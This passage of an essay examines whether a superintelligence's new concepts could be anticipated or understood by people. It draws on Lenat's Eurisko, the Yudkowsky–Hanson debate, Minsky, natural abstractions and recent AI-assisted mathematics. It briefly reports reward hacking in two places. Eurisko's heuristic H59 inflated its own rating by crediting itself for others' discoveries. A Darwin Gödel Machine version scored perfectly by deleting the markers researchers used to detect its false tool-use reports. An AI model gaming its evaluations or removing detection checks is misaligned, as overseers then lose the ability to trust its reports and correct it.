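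Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and not for numbers. In Eurisko, which he began in 1976, heuristics were concepts like any other, so they could modify one another. For years the results were terrible. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper, explains that many heuristics contained more than a page of code, and a small change to long code usually breaks it. AM had avoided this problem by luck. In LISP, the programming language Lenat used, short programs often correspond to useful mathematical ideas, so a small change to one often gave another. Lenat solved the problem by dividing each heuristic into many labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from sixty lines to three.

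In one case he describes, a general heuristic recommended loosening any operation that had often succeeded. Heuristics count as operations, and one called H12 had a good record, so Eurisko made a looser copy of it. Eurisko considered H12 only when several conditions all held, but it considered the copy when any one of them did. The copy came up much more often but was relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, gave each a limited chance of taking effect, and recorded how they performed. One of the rules that lasted was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

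So Eurisko had found a heuristic for making heuristics, as premise 1 requires. But any programmer would understand the rule, and many would have suggested it.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko is famous for its work on Traveller, a science-fiction game with a national tournament for designers of space fleets. Each player had a budget of a trillion credits for up to a hundred ships, and each ship involved about fifty choices. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles, compared the winners with the losers and turned the differences into design rules. This took 1,300 hours of computer time.

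The fleet that Lenat took to the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed fifteen of Eurisko's ships and five of the enemy's, which left 81 against 15. Three exchanges later, 46 ships remained against 1. The fleet won the tournament, and most of its opponents resigned early.

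One of Eurisko's tricks exploited a rule that a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left a crew of 100 and the ship could still fight as before.

Lenat says that Eurisko found loopholes in the rules, with little application to real naval design. These loopholes were unexpected uses of known ideas, and opponents could see what had happened without needing a new concept. One resigned after a few calculations, without firing a shot.

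The most interesting product was a more general rule to go nearly, but not all the way, to the extreme in almost every design decision. The organisers changed the tournament rules for 1982. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too little time to find a winning fleet in the first year. Using the "nearly extreme" rule, Eurisko quickly designed an almost defenceless ship that filled a key role in the new fleet, and it won again. This is good evidence that a heuristic learned in one search can shorten the next, though Lenat also had another year of experience.

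### Where Eurisko stalled

Eurisko did much less well in mathematics. It started with about 200 concepts, evaluated another thousand over 500 hours, and rated 200 of them as interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had left little in the field to discover, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

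Eurisko failed to improve itself at the deepest level. Lenat had stored the program's control code in a form that Eurisko could modify, but its changes always produced bugs. A heuristic called H59 caused another problem. It soon reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put some code where the rest of the program could not alter it. A system that can rewrite its own standards may raise its score without getting better.

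Lenat also wrote that a program learning from a simulator that follows Newton's physics may rediscover Newton's laws but will never find Einstein's. The same limit applies to any self-improving system that tests its ideas only against a model people have built. It may find consequences of the model that nobody noticed, but it has to test its ideas against the real world to find where the model is wrong.

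Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, gave a different explanation for why such programs stop. He argued that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program with little knowledge learns slowly. By his rough estimate, Eurisko had ten thousand pieces of knowledge and a six-year-old has a billion. He had begun a project called Cyc, which employed people to type in common knowledge, and he expected it to learn mostly on its own by about 1994, but it did not. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, had already observed that AM made superintelligent machines seem close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

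### How good the record is

Almost everything known about Eurisko comes from Lenat, who was open about his own part in its Traveller win. Every morning he read the night's results, deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone. Eurisko is a poor example of a system improving without help, because Lenat was choosing which of its rules to keep.

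The win is better documented, because a Traveller magazine published the results and the full design of the 1981 fleet. But a commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, an online discussion, suspects that much of the advantage came from automating a tedious game, which let Lenat test far more fleets than a person could with dice and paper. The game's designers had also used a computer, and their mathematical model produced a fleet of about twenty giant ships, so computing power alone didn't guarantee Eurisko's answer. Still, the commenter may well be right, because solving a simplified model is different from simulating thousands of battles.

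Researchers did little to settle such questions at the time. The computer scientist Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Such studies were hard to do for Eurisko because Lenat kept the code private. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code in November 2023 in a public archive of old Stanford files that Lenat's death had unlocked. The program now runs on modern computers, and *EURISKO*, seveno4's online copy of the code, includes instructions. If the Traveller files are complete, somebody could test how much Eurisko's ability to write new heuristics mattered by running the program with and without it.

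### A few deep insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky's case for rapid self-improvement relies on ideas that make many other ideas easier to find. His November 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* starts with developments that lead to others, which he calls cascades. He guesses that a cascade is how human brains pulled so far ahead of chimpanzee brains in a few million years. For example, getting better at modelling other individuals may have made our ancestors better at modelling themselves, which supported further advances. He admits that nobody can speak on this with authority.

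A summary of the post that MinibearRex (2012) republished on LessWrong defines an insight as a piece of information that makes many other problems easier to solve. Place-value notation, for example, lets a child multiply 47 by 86, which is tedious in Roman numerals. It also helps with division, decimals and bookkeeping.

Yudkowsky adds recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement a system makes to itself helps it find the next. Suppose a system takes 100 days to find its first improvement, and each improvement cuts the time needed for the next by 10 per cent. The first ten improvements then take about 651 days instead of 1,000, and the hundredth takes about four minutes. But if each improvement is also 12 per cent harder to find than the last, each takes slightly longer than the one before, and there is no intelligence explosion. The dispute about speed depends heavily on which of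 these effects is larger. The arithmetic is the same whether the improvements are deep new concepts or faster memory chips.

Hanson expected progress to come mostly from the many small, shared improvements that he thought Engelbart's team had lacked. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The lead can be bigger when design is "lumpy", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. "Info leaks" shrink the lead because rivals copy what they learn. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life mainly because information leaked more. He also noted that bursts in which tools improve one another usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

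Yudkowsky accepted the factors on Hanson's list but expected less sharing. Engelbart could show his computer mouse to fellow scientists because they wanted much the same things. Yudkowsky thought AI projects with different values would be less likely to co-operate.

If Yudkowsky is right, one system could develop important concepts in quick succession, and outsiders might see their effects before learning of the concepts themselves. If Hanson is right, new concepts would mostly be small and would spread among many firms and systems, so people could learn each one before the next arrived.

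If Hanson is right, a sudden conceptual surprise is less likely, but an AI's concepts could still end up far from ours. Modern chip-making developed largely through small improvements, and an engineer from 1950 would need years of study to follow it. If small steps came faster than people could study them, people would fall behind even though no single step was difficult. Yudkowsky's view doesn't imply that any concept is beyond human grasp. Primary schools teach place-value notation, which was one of the most useful insights in history.

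Lenat's experience partly supports each side. Eurisko began to work when he found a better way to represent heuristics, which looks like a single insight that made many other things easier. His later view that programs learn slowly because they know too little fits Hanson's position better, and Hanson admired Cyc for that reason. But by 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc had a lot of content and still didn't learn fast, so knowledge in that form was evidently not enough.

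### A mind that keeps creating

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues more directly that new concepts would keep coming. In the post *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* (tsvibt, 2023), he considers a mind that has become much more capable than all the minds around it. It can't have copied the understanding that put it ahead, because nobody else had it. It must have created that understanding, and whatever enabled it to do so will probably take it much further.

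He doubts that people could stop this by freezing a very strong mind once it is good enough. They can freeze current AI, he says, by ending the training and using the result as it stands. But using an idea is hard to separate from extending it. A chess player who knows that pieces should come out early still has to work out what this means when a useful move would block her own bishop, and in doing so she already creates a small new idea.

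His best example is the history of writing. Scribes borrowed the sign for one word to write another that sounded similar, or combined two signs to make the meaning clear. Each scribe was only trying to record a particular piece of speech with the signs available. Over time, these small solutions added up to new scripts, including an alphabet. This is good evidence that routine work can produce a new concept. It also fits Hanson's account of progress better than Yudkowsky's, since many people contributed small steps. The alphabet was also so easy to learn that children now master it at five or six.

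A commenter objected that current neural networks do a lot of reasoning that they then throw away, so separating use from learning can't be as unnatural as Benson-Tilsen suggests. Benson-Tilsen replied that when people perform some language tasks, they do something crucial that language models don't, even when the models perform well. Even if he is right, a much stronger system might not have to work the way people do.

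A larger problem is that Benson-Tilsen assumes, as he mentions in reply to another comment, that being much more capable requires much more understanding. A system could also get far ahead through speed, memory or thousands of copies of itself, without necessarily creating any concepts. Even where he is right, his argument shows only that the concepts would be new to everyone else, not whether anyone could learn them.

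### AI systems that have improved AI

Eurisko found an improvement to LISP, the language it was written in, that involved no new concepts and that everyone understood at once. LISP has two tests for equality, a fast one that works only in some cases and a slower one that always works. Eurisko detected the relationship between them and tried running the fast test first. To Lenat's surprise, this saved time, because the slower test had a bug that made it waste effort on identical items. The programmers fixed the bug immediately.

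Recent cases are more impressive but similar in kind. In AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind described in a 2025 white paper, Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a piece of code. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One task was to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training involves multiplying large grids of numbers, which the computer has to split into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the grid. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing block sizes that made the multiplication 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

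AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Google chose the rule over a neural network partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. These gains are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are far from an intelligence explosion. If every round of self-improvement cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

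The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name, comes closer to Eurisko. It is a programming assistant that rewrites its own code, although its underlying language model stays the same. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The changes included viewing part of a file instead of all of it, keeping a record of failed attempts, and producing several solutions before choosing one, all of which human programmers also do. In a separate test, the researchers asked the system to stop falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these reports, much as H59 had raised its own rating four decades earlier.

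In both cases people could read the improvements. The method made this likely, because the systems wrote ordinary program code, starting from code that people had written. But a language model stores most of what it learns in billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way they read code. Even a change that engineers fully understand, such as a better block size, might let them train a larger model, and that model might form concepts they don't understand.

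AlphaZero developed chess concepts that were new to human experts without self-improvement, through a training procedure that any competent programmer can follow. World champions had to study puzzles to learn some of these concepts. A self-improving system could likewise arrive at concepts that humans don't have through a series of changes that are all easy to explain. It could also put the same effort into becoming faster and cheaper to run, and gain no new concepts.

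## The counterargument from shared directions of search

Two people who have lost their house keys will probably both check their coat pockets before they lift the floorboards, because pockets are quick to search and often have keys in them. Even if one of them can search a hundred times faster than the other, she still has good reason to start with the pockets.

The main reply to the argument about superintelligence is that a superintelligence would search for ideas in the same directions as people, only further. Even a superintelligence would have limited time and memory, so it should start with simple and useful ideas, as people have for thousands of years. On this view, called bounded surprise, its new ideas would lie within a limited distance of ours.

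### Minsky's argument about aliens

The best-known version of this reply is about extraterrestrials. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) expected that people could converse with aliens who wanted to co-operate, because both would think in similar ways. He admitted his arguments were "very weak" and said he would pretend, for brevity, that things were clearer than they are.

One of Minsky's arguments, which he labels economics, starts from the fact that every mind has to manage limited space, time and materials. A scene with fifty features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A creature that treated every subset as a separate thing would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. If it groups the features into objects instead, it can recognise a cup in different light and use what it learned about cups yesterday. Minsky makes a similar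 case for causes, which help a creature predict what its actions will do, and for goals, which help it decide how to spend its time. He also expects aliens to split hard problems into easier ones and to plan before they fill in the details.

Minsky sees no way to prove that every problem-solver must work like this, but he knows of no other method as powerful. That is weak evidence in this dispute, because he would not have known of a method that people cannot conceive of. Even minds that all think in terms of objects, causes and goals may think of very different ones. For example, a Roman engineer thought in those terms but would not have anticipated the transistor.

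The argument Minsky calls sparseness is about particular ideas. It holds that when simple processes produce similar things, those things tend to be identical. His evidence comes from a survey of Turing machines, imaginary computers that move along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a list of rules. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote out the possible lists of rules one by one, starting with the shortest, and looked at what each machine did.

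Marvin Minsky and Daniel Bobrow tested a few thousand simple Turing machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky calls these A-machines. A B-machine, which counts in a similar but not identical way, would need a much longer list of rules. Any mind that searches simple processes first should therefore find many A-machines before it finds one B-machine.

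Minsky explains this by noting that a few rules can have a vast number of consequences, but there are far more possible sets of consequences than short lists of rules to produce them. If you change one consequence slightly, usually no short list of rules produces the new set. For example, if you tried to remove the number 4 from arithmetic, you would have to decide what 2 plus 2 is. If you chose 5, then 5 would be even, and so would 7 and 9. Once you had fixed everything else to match, you would only have renamed the old numbers.

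As a schoolboy, Minsky tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of two, and he later concluded, wrongly, that no such arithmetic exists. One can be built by letting equal amounts of all three signs cancel out and having the signs multiply in a cycle. The result obeys the usual rules of algebra, but it is the complex numbers, which mathematicians had already reached by another route. The example therefore still supports Minsky's principle.

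The survey covers only machines with very few rules, which can't do much that is more interesting than counting. Slightly larger machines vary far more in what they do. One machine with only five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that no five-state machine runs for longer before stopping. Nobody would guess that such a machine exists from watching the ones that count. So sparseness is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to have our arithmetic, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the superintelligence would find among larger machines.

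An imaginary critic in Minsky's essay asks about aliens who have evolved so far beyond us that their concerns are unintelligible. Minsky concedes that communication may then be impossible, and that his arguments may cover only "relatively early stages of mental evolution", when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. At later stages, we might have little in common with such aliens except ways of keeping account of space and time. His argument is therefore more convincing for a system that has only just surpassed people than for its distant successors.

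### Discoveries made more than once

People often arrive at the same idea separately. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Scheele and Priestley both isolated oxygen, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 such cases. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries appear to have only one discoverer because the others gave up when they saw that someone else had made the discovery first.

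These cases show that an idea can become easy to find once certain other ideas are known. But the discoverers had read many of the same books, so the cases don't show that very different searchers would find the same idea. Darwin and Wallace, for example, both said that Malthus's essay on population had helped them arrive at natural selection.

Societies that had no contact with each other are a better test, and the results are mixed. The Maya wrote numbers with place values and a zero, as people in India did, which is what Minsky would expect. But the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures and, as far as archaeologists know, never built a cart. They had few animals that could have pulled one, so a cart would have been less useful to them. A civilisation can have a simple idea within easy reach and still not use it if the circumstances don't favour it.

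All of these people also had human brains. The best evidence so far from a different kind of searcher comes from AlphaZero, which rediscovered much of human chess knowledge without seeing a human game but also found ideas that world champions had missed.

### How far apart two searches can be

Some arithmetic gives an idea of how much surprise is left if two searchers do start in the same places. Suppose each has its own language and tries ideas in order of length, measured in bits. By the invariance theorem, there is a limit on how much longer an idea can be in one language than in the other. Call this limit $c$. An idea that takes $k$ bits for one searcher takes at most $k + c$ bits for the other. Since there are $2^{n+1} - 2$ strings of between 1 and $n$ bits, the idea's place in the second searcher's list is at most

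$$2^{k+c+1} - 2$$

If $k$ is 20 and $c$ is 10, the idea is among the first 2.1 million for one searcher and the first 2.1 billion for the other. The last column of the table shows how long a person would take to get through each list at one idea per second.

| Longest idea | Ideas in the list | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2.1 million | 24 days |
| 30 bits | 2.1 billion | 68 years |
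| 40 bits | 2.2 trillion | 70,000 years |

Even with this bound, a person could wait a lifetime for an idea that the other searcher had in the first month. Ten bits is also a generous assumption. The limit between two real languages could easily be hundreds of bits, which would make the bound useless in practice.

The table can also make extra search look unimpressive. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of ideas to try, so trying a million times as many ideas extends the search by only about 20 bits, or less than three characters of text. A superintelligence might search in the same direction as humans and get only slightly further, even with the output of a thousand power stations.

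But a list that stops at 20 bits contains about one in a million of the strings in a list that stops at 40, so nearly everything the stronger searcher tries is new to the weaker one. Sparseness suggests that most of the extra strings are useless or repeat something shorter. Even so, if one in a billion were a useful new idea, there would be about 2,200 of them.

The limit $c$ also changes if a searcher stores what it learns. Once a system has given a new concept a short name, it can refer to the concept in few bits, while anyone without the concept has to write out its definition. Suppose a machine has three new concepts, each of which takes 15 bits to define in our language. A plan that uses all three could be 45 bits longer for us, which would put it 35 trillion times further down our list. At one idea per second, a person would need more than a million years to try that many ideas. But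 45 bits is only about six characters of text, so the machine could tell us the definitions in a moment.

Real definitions are much longer than this and real searches are much less blind, but the effort of teaching a concept still grows in proportion to its length, while the effort of guessing it doubles with every bit. The counterargument therefore supports the claim that we could understand a superintelligence's ideas better than the claim that we could anticipate them. It counts against premise 3 but does little against premise 4, at least until somebody explains the ideas.

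### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has a different reason to expect minds to share concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out on LessWrong in 2021, depends more on the world than on how minds search. Someone across the room from a balloon can predict nearly everything about how it will affect them from its size, pressure and temperature, without tracking its enormous number of air molecules. The details of each molecule's path are lost in noise over that distance. Any mind that wants to predict things at a distance therefore has a reason to use the same few quantities. Wentworth claims that most of the world can be summarised like this, that people's everyday concepts are largely such summaries, and that a wide range of other minds would learn them too.

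In later work, Wentworth and David Lorell gave two conditions for a summary to count as natural. Suppose you toss a bent coin a thousand times. Once you know how strongly the coin favours heads, the first 500 tosses don't help you predict the rest. You can also estimate this bias well from any few hundred of the tosses. The bias meets both conditions, so it is a natural summary. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two reasoners make the same predictions about the observations, and each has a summary that meets both conditions, then each can work out the other's summary from their own, at least approximately.

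This is a good reason to expect a machine to share many of our concepts of ordinary objects. But the theorem covers only reasoners who make the same predictions, and a superintelligence would presumably use its new concepts where it could predict things that we can't.

The hypothesis also doesn't imply that people have already found all the natural summaries. Air had a pressure long before anyone had the concept. A system that had better instruments, or that kept track of millions of variables at once, might find summaries that nobody has noticed and that are as useful as pressure. If they were also as compact as pressure, people could probably learn them. Like the arithmetic above, the hypothesis counts more against concepts people could never learn than against concepts they don't expect.

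### Whether neural networks converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave the idea some experimental support in their 2024 paper *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared model of reality. Their reasons resemble Minsky's. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world, and training favours the simple ones.

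To test this, they gave about a thousand pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model. The score was the fraction of the ten that matched. Language models that were better at predicting text generally agreed more with the vision models. The best score was about 0.16, while chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 should count as strong agreement.

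The result is harder to interpret partly because a network's size alone can raise its similarity scores, as Fabian Gröger and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in how the models arranged items overall then disappeared, but the models still placed the same items close together. For example, they might all place wolves next to dogs but differ in where they place animals as a whole relative to vehicles.

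In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues questioned a more basic assumption, that networks which behave alike are alike inside. They studied small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Visitors to a website had bred these networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked. The researchers then used standard training to make other networks draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced nearly identical pictures but responded differently to changes. Changing one number in a bred network might open the skull's mouth neatly, while similar changes in a trained network usually distorted the whole picture. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, which have to do much more than produce one picture.

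The remaining agreement could also come from the training data. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they tend to photograph things they have words for. Two networks could agree because both learned from people, so their agreement may not extend to a mind that learned from other sources.

### Ideas a community is unlikely to propose

A research community can also miss ideas that need no new concepts. In *Alien Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) try to measure how likely this is. They call an idea cognitively available if typical researchers would naturally propose it, given their past work. Cognitive availability is close to salience, the last of the four grades of access, but applies to a whole community.

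They started with 7,339 papers about language models from three leading conferences. A language model broke each paper into short statements of its techniques and insights, 39,028 in all. Grouping similar statements produced 2,457 "idea atoms", which recur across papers. The researchers then trained one small model to judge whether a set of atoms fits together as a project, and another to estimate how likely researchers would be to come up with it. They define availability as

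$$A(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{R}}\left[\log p(S \mid r)\right]$$

Here $S$ is a set of atoms, $r$ is a researcher's background, and $p(S \mid r)$ is the probability that someone with that background would propose $S$. The formula averages the logarithm of this probability over the community. "Alien" ideas score high for fitting together and low for availability.

The researchers generated 10,000 candidates of three atoms each and kept the best 300. For comparison, they asked Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro for novel but feasible combinations. Both language models repeatedly used a narrow set of popular atoms, while the new method used a much wider range. On average, the new method's ideas shared 1.66 of their three atoms with the most similar real paper, compared with 1.01 for random combinations. When a language model wrote up the new method's ideas in full, they were further from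 existing papers than those from Claude and Gemini.

Sharing atoms with a real paper is a rather weak test of whether an idea is good. Artiles and colleagues didn't carry out any of the projects or ask researchers whether the ideas surprised them. Their grouping step also left out 42.4 per cent of the statements because too few papers contained anything similar. Some of the most original ideas may have been among these. They acknowledge that the system can only recombine existing concepts.

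Even so, the number of possible combinations makes bounded surprise less reassuring. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose three of the 2,457 atoms, and the field had published 7,339 papers. Most of the combinations are surely worthless, but if one in a million were a good project, there would be nearly 2,500 good projects made entirely of ideas that researchers already had.

### The Jacobian conjecture

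Mathematics is a better test of whether machines find new ideas, because a proof is right or wrong whether or not anyone expected it. In 2026, AI systems began to settle questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. The clearest case is the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The conjecture is, roughly, that if you can reverse such a map near every point, you can reverse the whole map.

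In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is a map that fits on three lines. It sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz independently checked it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

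Almost anyone who knows some algebra can check the map, but it is hard to see how anyone would find it. A map of this kind has to satisfy 1,329 equations with only 360 adjustable coefficients, according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find one (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026).

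He also showed that the map comes from a fact in school algebra. You can split the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which bracket you take out. If a map multiplies a linear factor by a quadratic one, most results therefore come from three different pairs of factors, so you can't reverse the map overall. But if the two factors have no root in common, a tiny change in the cubic can't swap one bracket for another, so you can reverse the map nearby. The remaining difficulty is to find a slice of this construction that has the same form as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could confirm by calculation that one slice works, but said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

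Mathematicians caught up quickly. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that David Speyer had a geometric explanation within four days, and extends it to every higher dimension. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found a counterexample without AI. In September, his paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gave a route that uses only very elementary mathematics.

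This fits bounded surprise well, because the idea was hard to guess but easy to teach, and it needed no concept that mathematicians lacked. It is less reassuring about whether humans can anticipate such ideas, since specialists had missed this one for 87 years. The explanations may also involve some hindsight. Once people know a result, they can usually find a way to reach it from familiar ideas, but this doesn't show that the machine reached it the same way.

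Another 2026 result was an AI-assisted counterexample, which appeared in May, to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of mathematical discovery with AI, explains that the counterexample used methods from a neighbouring part of algebraic number theory that people working on such problems did not usually use. The mathematician Will Sawin later found a better proof. Humans had developed the methods but had rarely tried them on this problem, much as Wolfram expected of analogies between fields.

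### Navier–Stokes

The most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that such a flow can. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours.

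OpenAI's proof covers the versions of the official problem in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, but not the unforced versions that most people have in mind, and the company said it would not claim the prize. It also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the code compiled and that most of the community therefore accepted the result. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that such a check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct, because the computer checks only the formal version.

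At first, people learned very little from the proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Gómez-Serrano said that the 166-page paper was not written for humans. By November, two mathematicians at Fudan University had written a two-part account meant to be readable. Lei and Ren (2026) claim no original mathematics in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*.

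The proof starts with a swirling flow that collapses towards a point and speeds up without limit. This flow doesn't quite satisfy the equations because it lacks some momentum, which the proof supplies with short bursts of ripples. The swirl stretches each burst and makes it grow, and then the fluid's viscosity damps it. The ripples' velocity averages out to almost nothing, but the momentum they carry doesn't, because it depends on the velocity squared. An alternating current heats a kettle for the same reason, even though the current averages zero. Repeated corrections then shrink the remaining error until it is smooth enough to count as the outside force.

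Lei and Ren list human precedents for most of these parts. In 1986, Craik and Criminale described waves that grow on a background flow. Mathematicians who study fluids had also often used ripples to supply a chosen average force. In most of that work they could choose the ripples fairly freely, but here the ripples have to obey the equations of the collapsing flow, which limits the directions in which they can carry momentum. Much of the proof fits the parts together under this limit. That is a real achievement, and it looks much more like a new combination of known ideas than an alien concept.

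Few specialists were surprised that the flow can break down, although they had been unable to prove it. In a post on related work, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao wrote that people now widely expected a breakdown to be possible, even without an outside force. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

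A rival team was also close. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent about a year using AI tools to extend Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's programme. OpenAI also published a proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and this proof needed no outside force. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) give their own proof in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*. They report that Alpöge and Buckmaster had finished an unpublished proof for the forced case before OpenAI released its paper, and that it used the same kind of growing wave and the same simplified equations for the wave's size.

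This case is weaker evidence of convergence than it first appears, because the ten thousand agents and the two mathematicians with AI tools may not have made their simultaneous discovery independently. Both sides could build on the same published work, and they disagree about whether there were other links. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about his approach than it admits. OpenAI denies that it saw the pair's work before they released it. But in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company adds that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

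### Who chose the problems

Some of the resemblance between machine mathematics and human mathematics comes from the choice of problems. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, serious mathematicians who knew what to ask and could recognise an answer prompted nearly all of the recent results. Many of the problems were in combinatorics and number theory, partly because convenient lists existed, such as the roughly seven hundred Erdős problems collected by Thomas Bloom. Akhil Mathew, another mathematician, suggested the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample. OpenAI's staff pointed their agents at the Millennium problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them.

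Machines have more freedom in how they work on a problem. *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (2026) describes how a team of GPT and Claude models found a counterexample to a conjecture about functions pieced together from polynomials. Humans advised on which targets were mathematically important, and one of the models assigned the tasks and decided when to change direction. The decisive test for a counterexample came from an attempt to prove something else.

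Counterexamples are also an unusually favourable kind of result, because one is enough to disprove a general claim and people can often check it without following how the machine found it. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten notable conjectures that AI had reportedly disproved that year. It warns that one disproof is apparently invalid because the system used a mathematical object that the conjecture excludes.

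In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many have proofs checked in Lean, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. A collection this large could allow a better test than a few famous cases. Mathematicians could take a random sample, record which proofs define something new, and see later whether anyone uses the definitions for other problems. If people kept using one, that would be good evidence that the model had contributed a new concept to mathematics.

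Such a sample would still contain only answers to questions that made sense to people. A system that chose its own questions might study objects that no mathematician has thought to define, and its success with human problems is weak evidence about what it would discover in those objects.

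## What can be predicted about ideas one does not have

Premise 4 holds that people cannot anticipate what they cannot conceive. Whether that is true depends on what they are trying to forecast. In 2025 nobody could have written down the three-line map that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, but a mathematician could have correctly predicted that AI systems would soon settle some old conjectures, and that counterexamples would come early because they are easy to check.

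### Two chess players with the same forecast

Yudkowsky explains Vingean uncertainty with two chess players, Deep Blue and an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random with those probabilities, so if you give a pawn move 30 per cent, RandomBlue plays it 30 per cent of the time. You have the same forecast for both players' moves in any position, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

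Suppose, for example, that three moves always look equally good to you, but only one of them is good. You give each a one-in-three chance of being played. Deep Blue finds the good move every time. RandomBlue finds it a third of the time, and its chance of finding it forty times in a row is about one in 12 quintillion. Your forecasts are well calibrated for both players because you can't tell which move is good, even though Deep Blue can.

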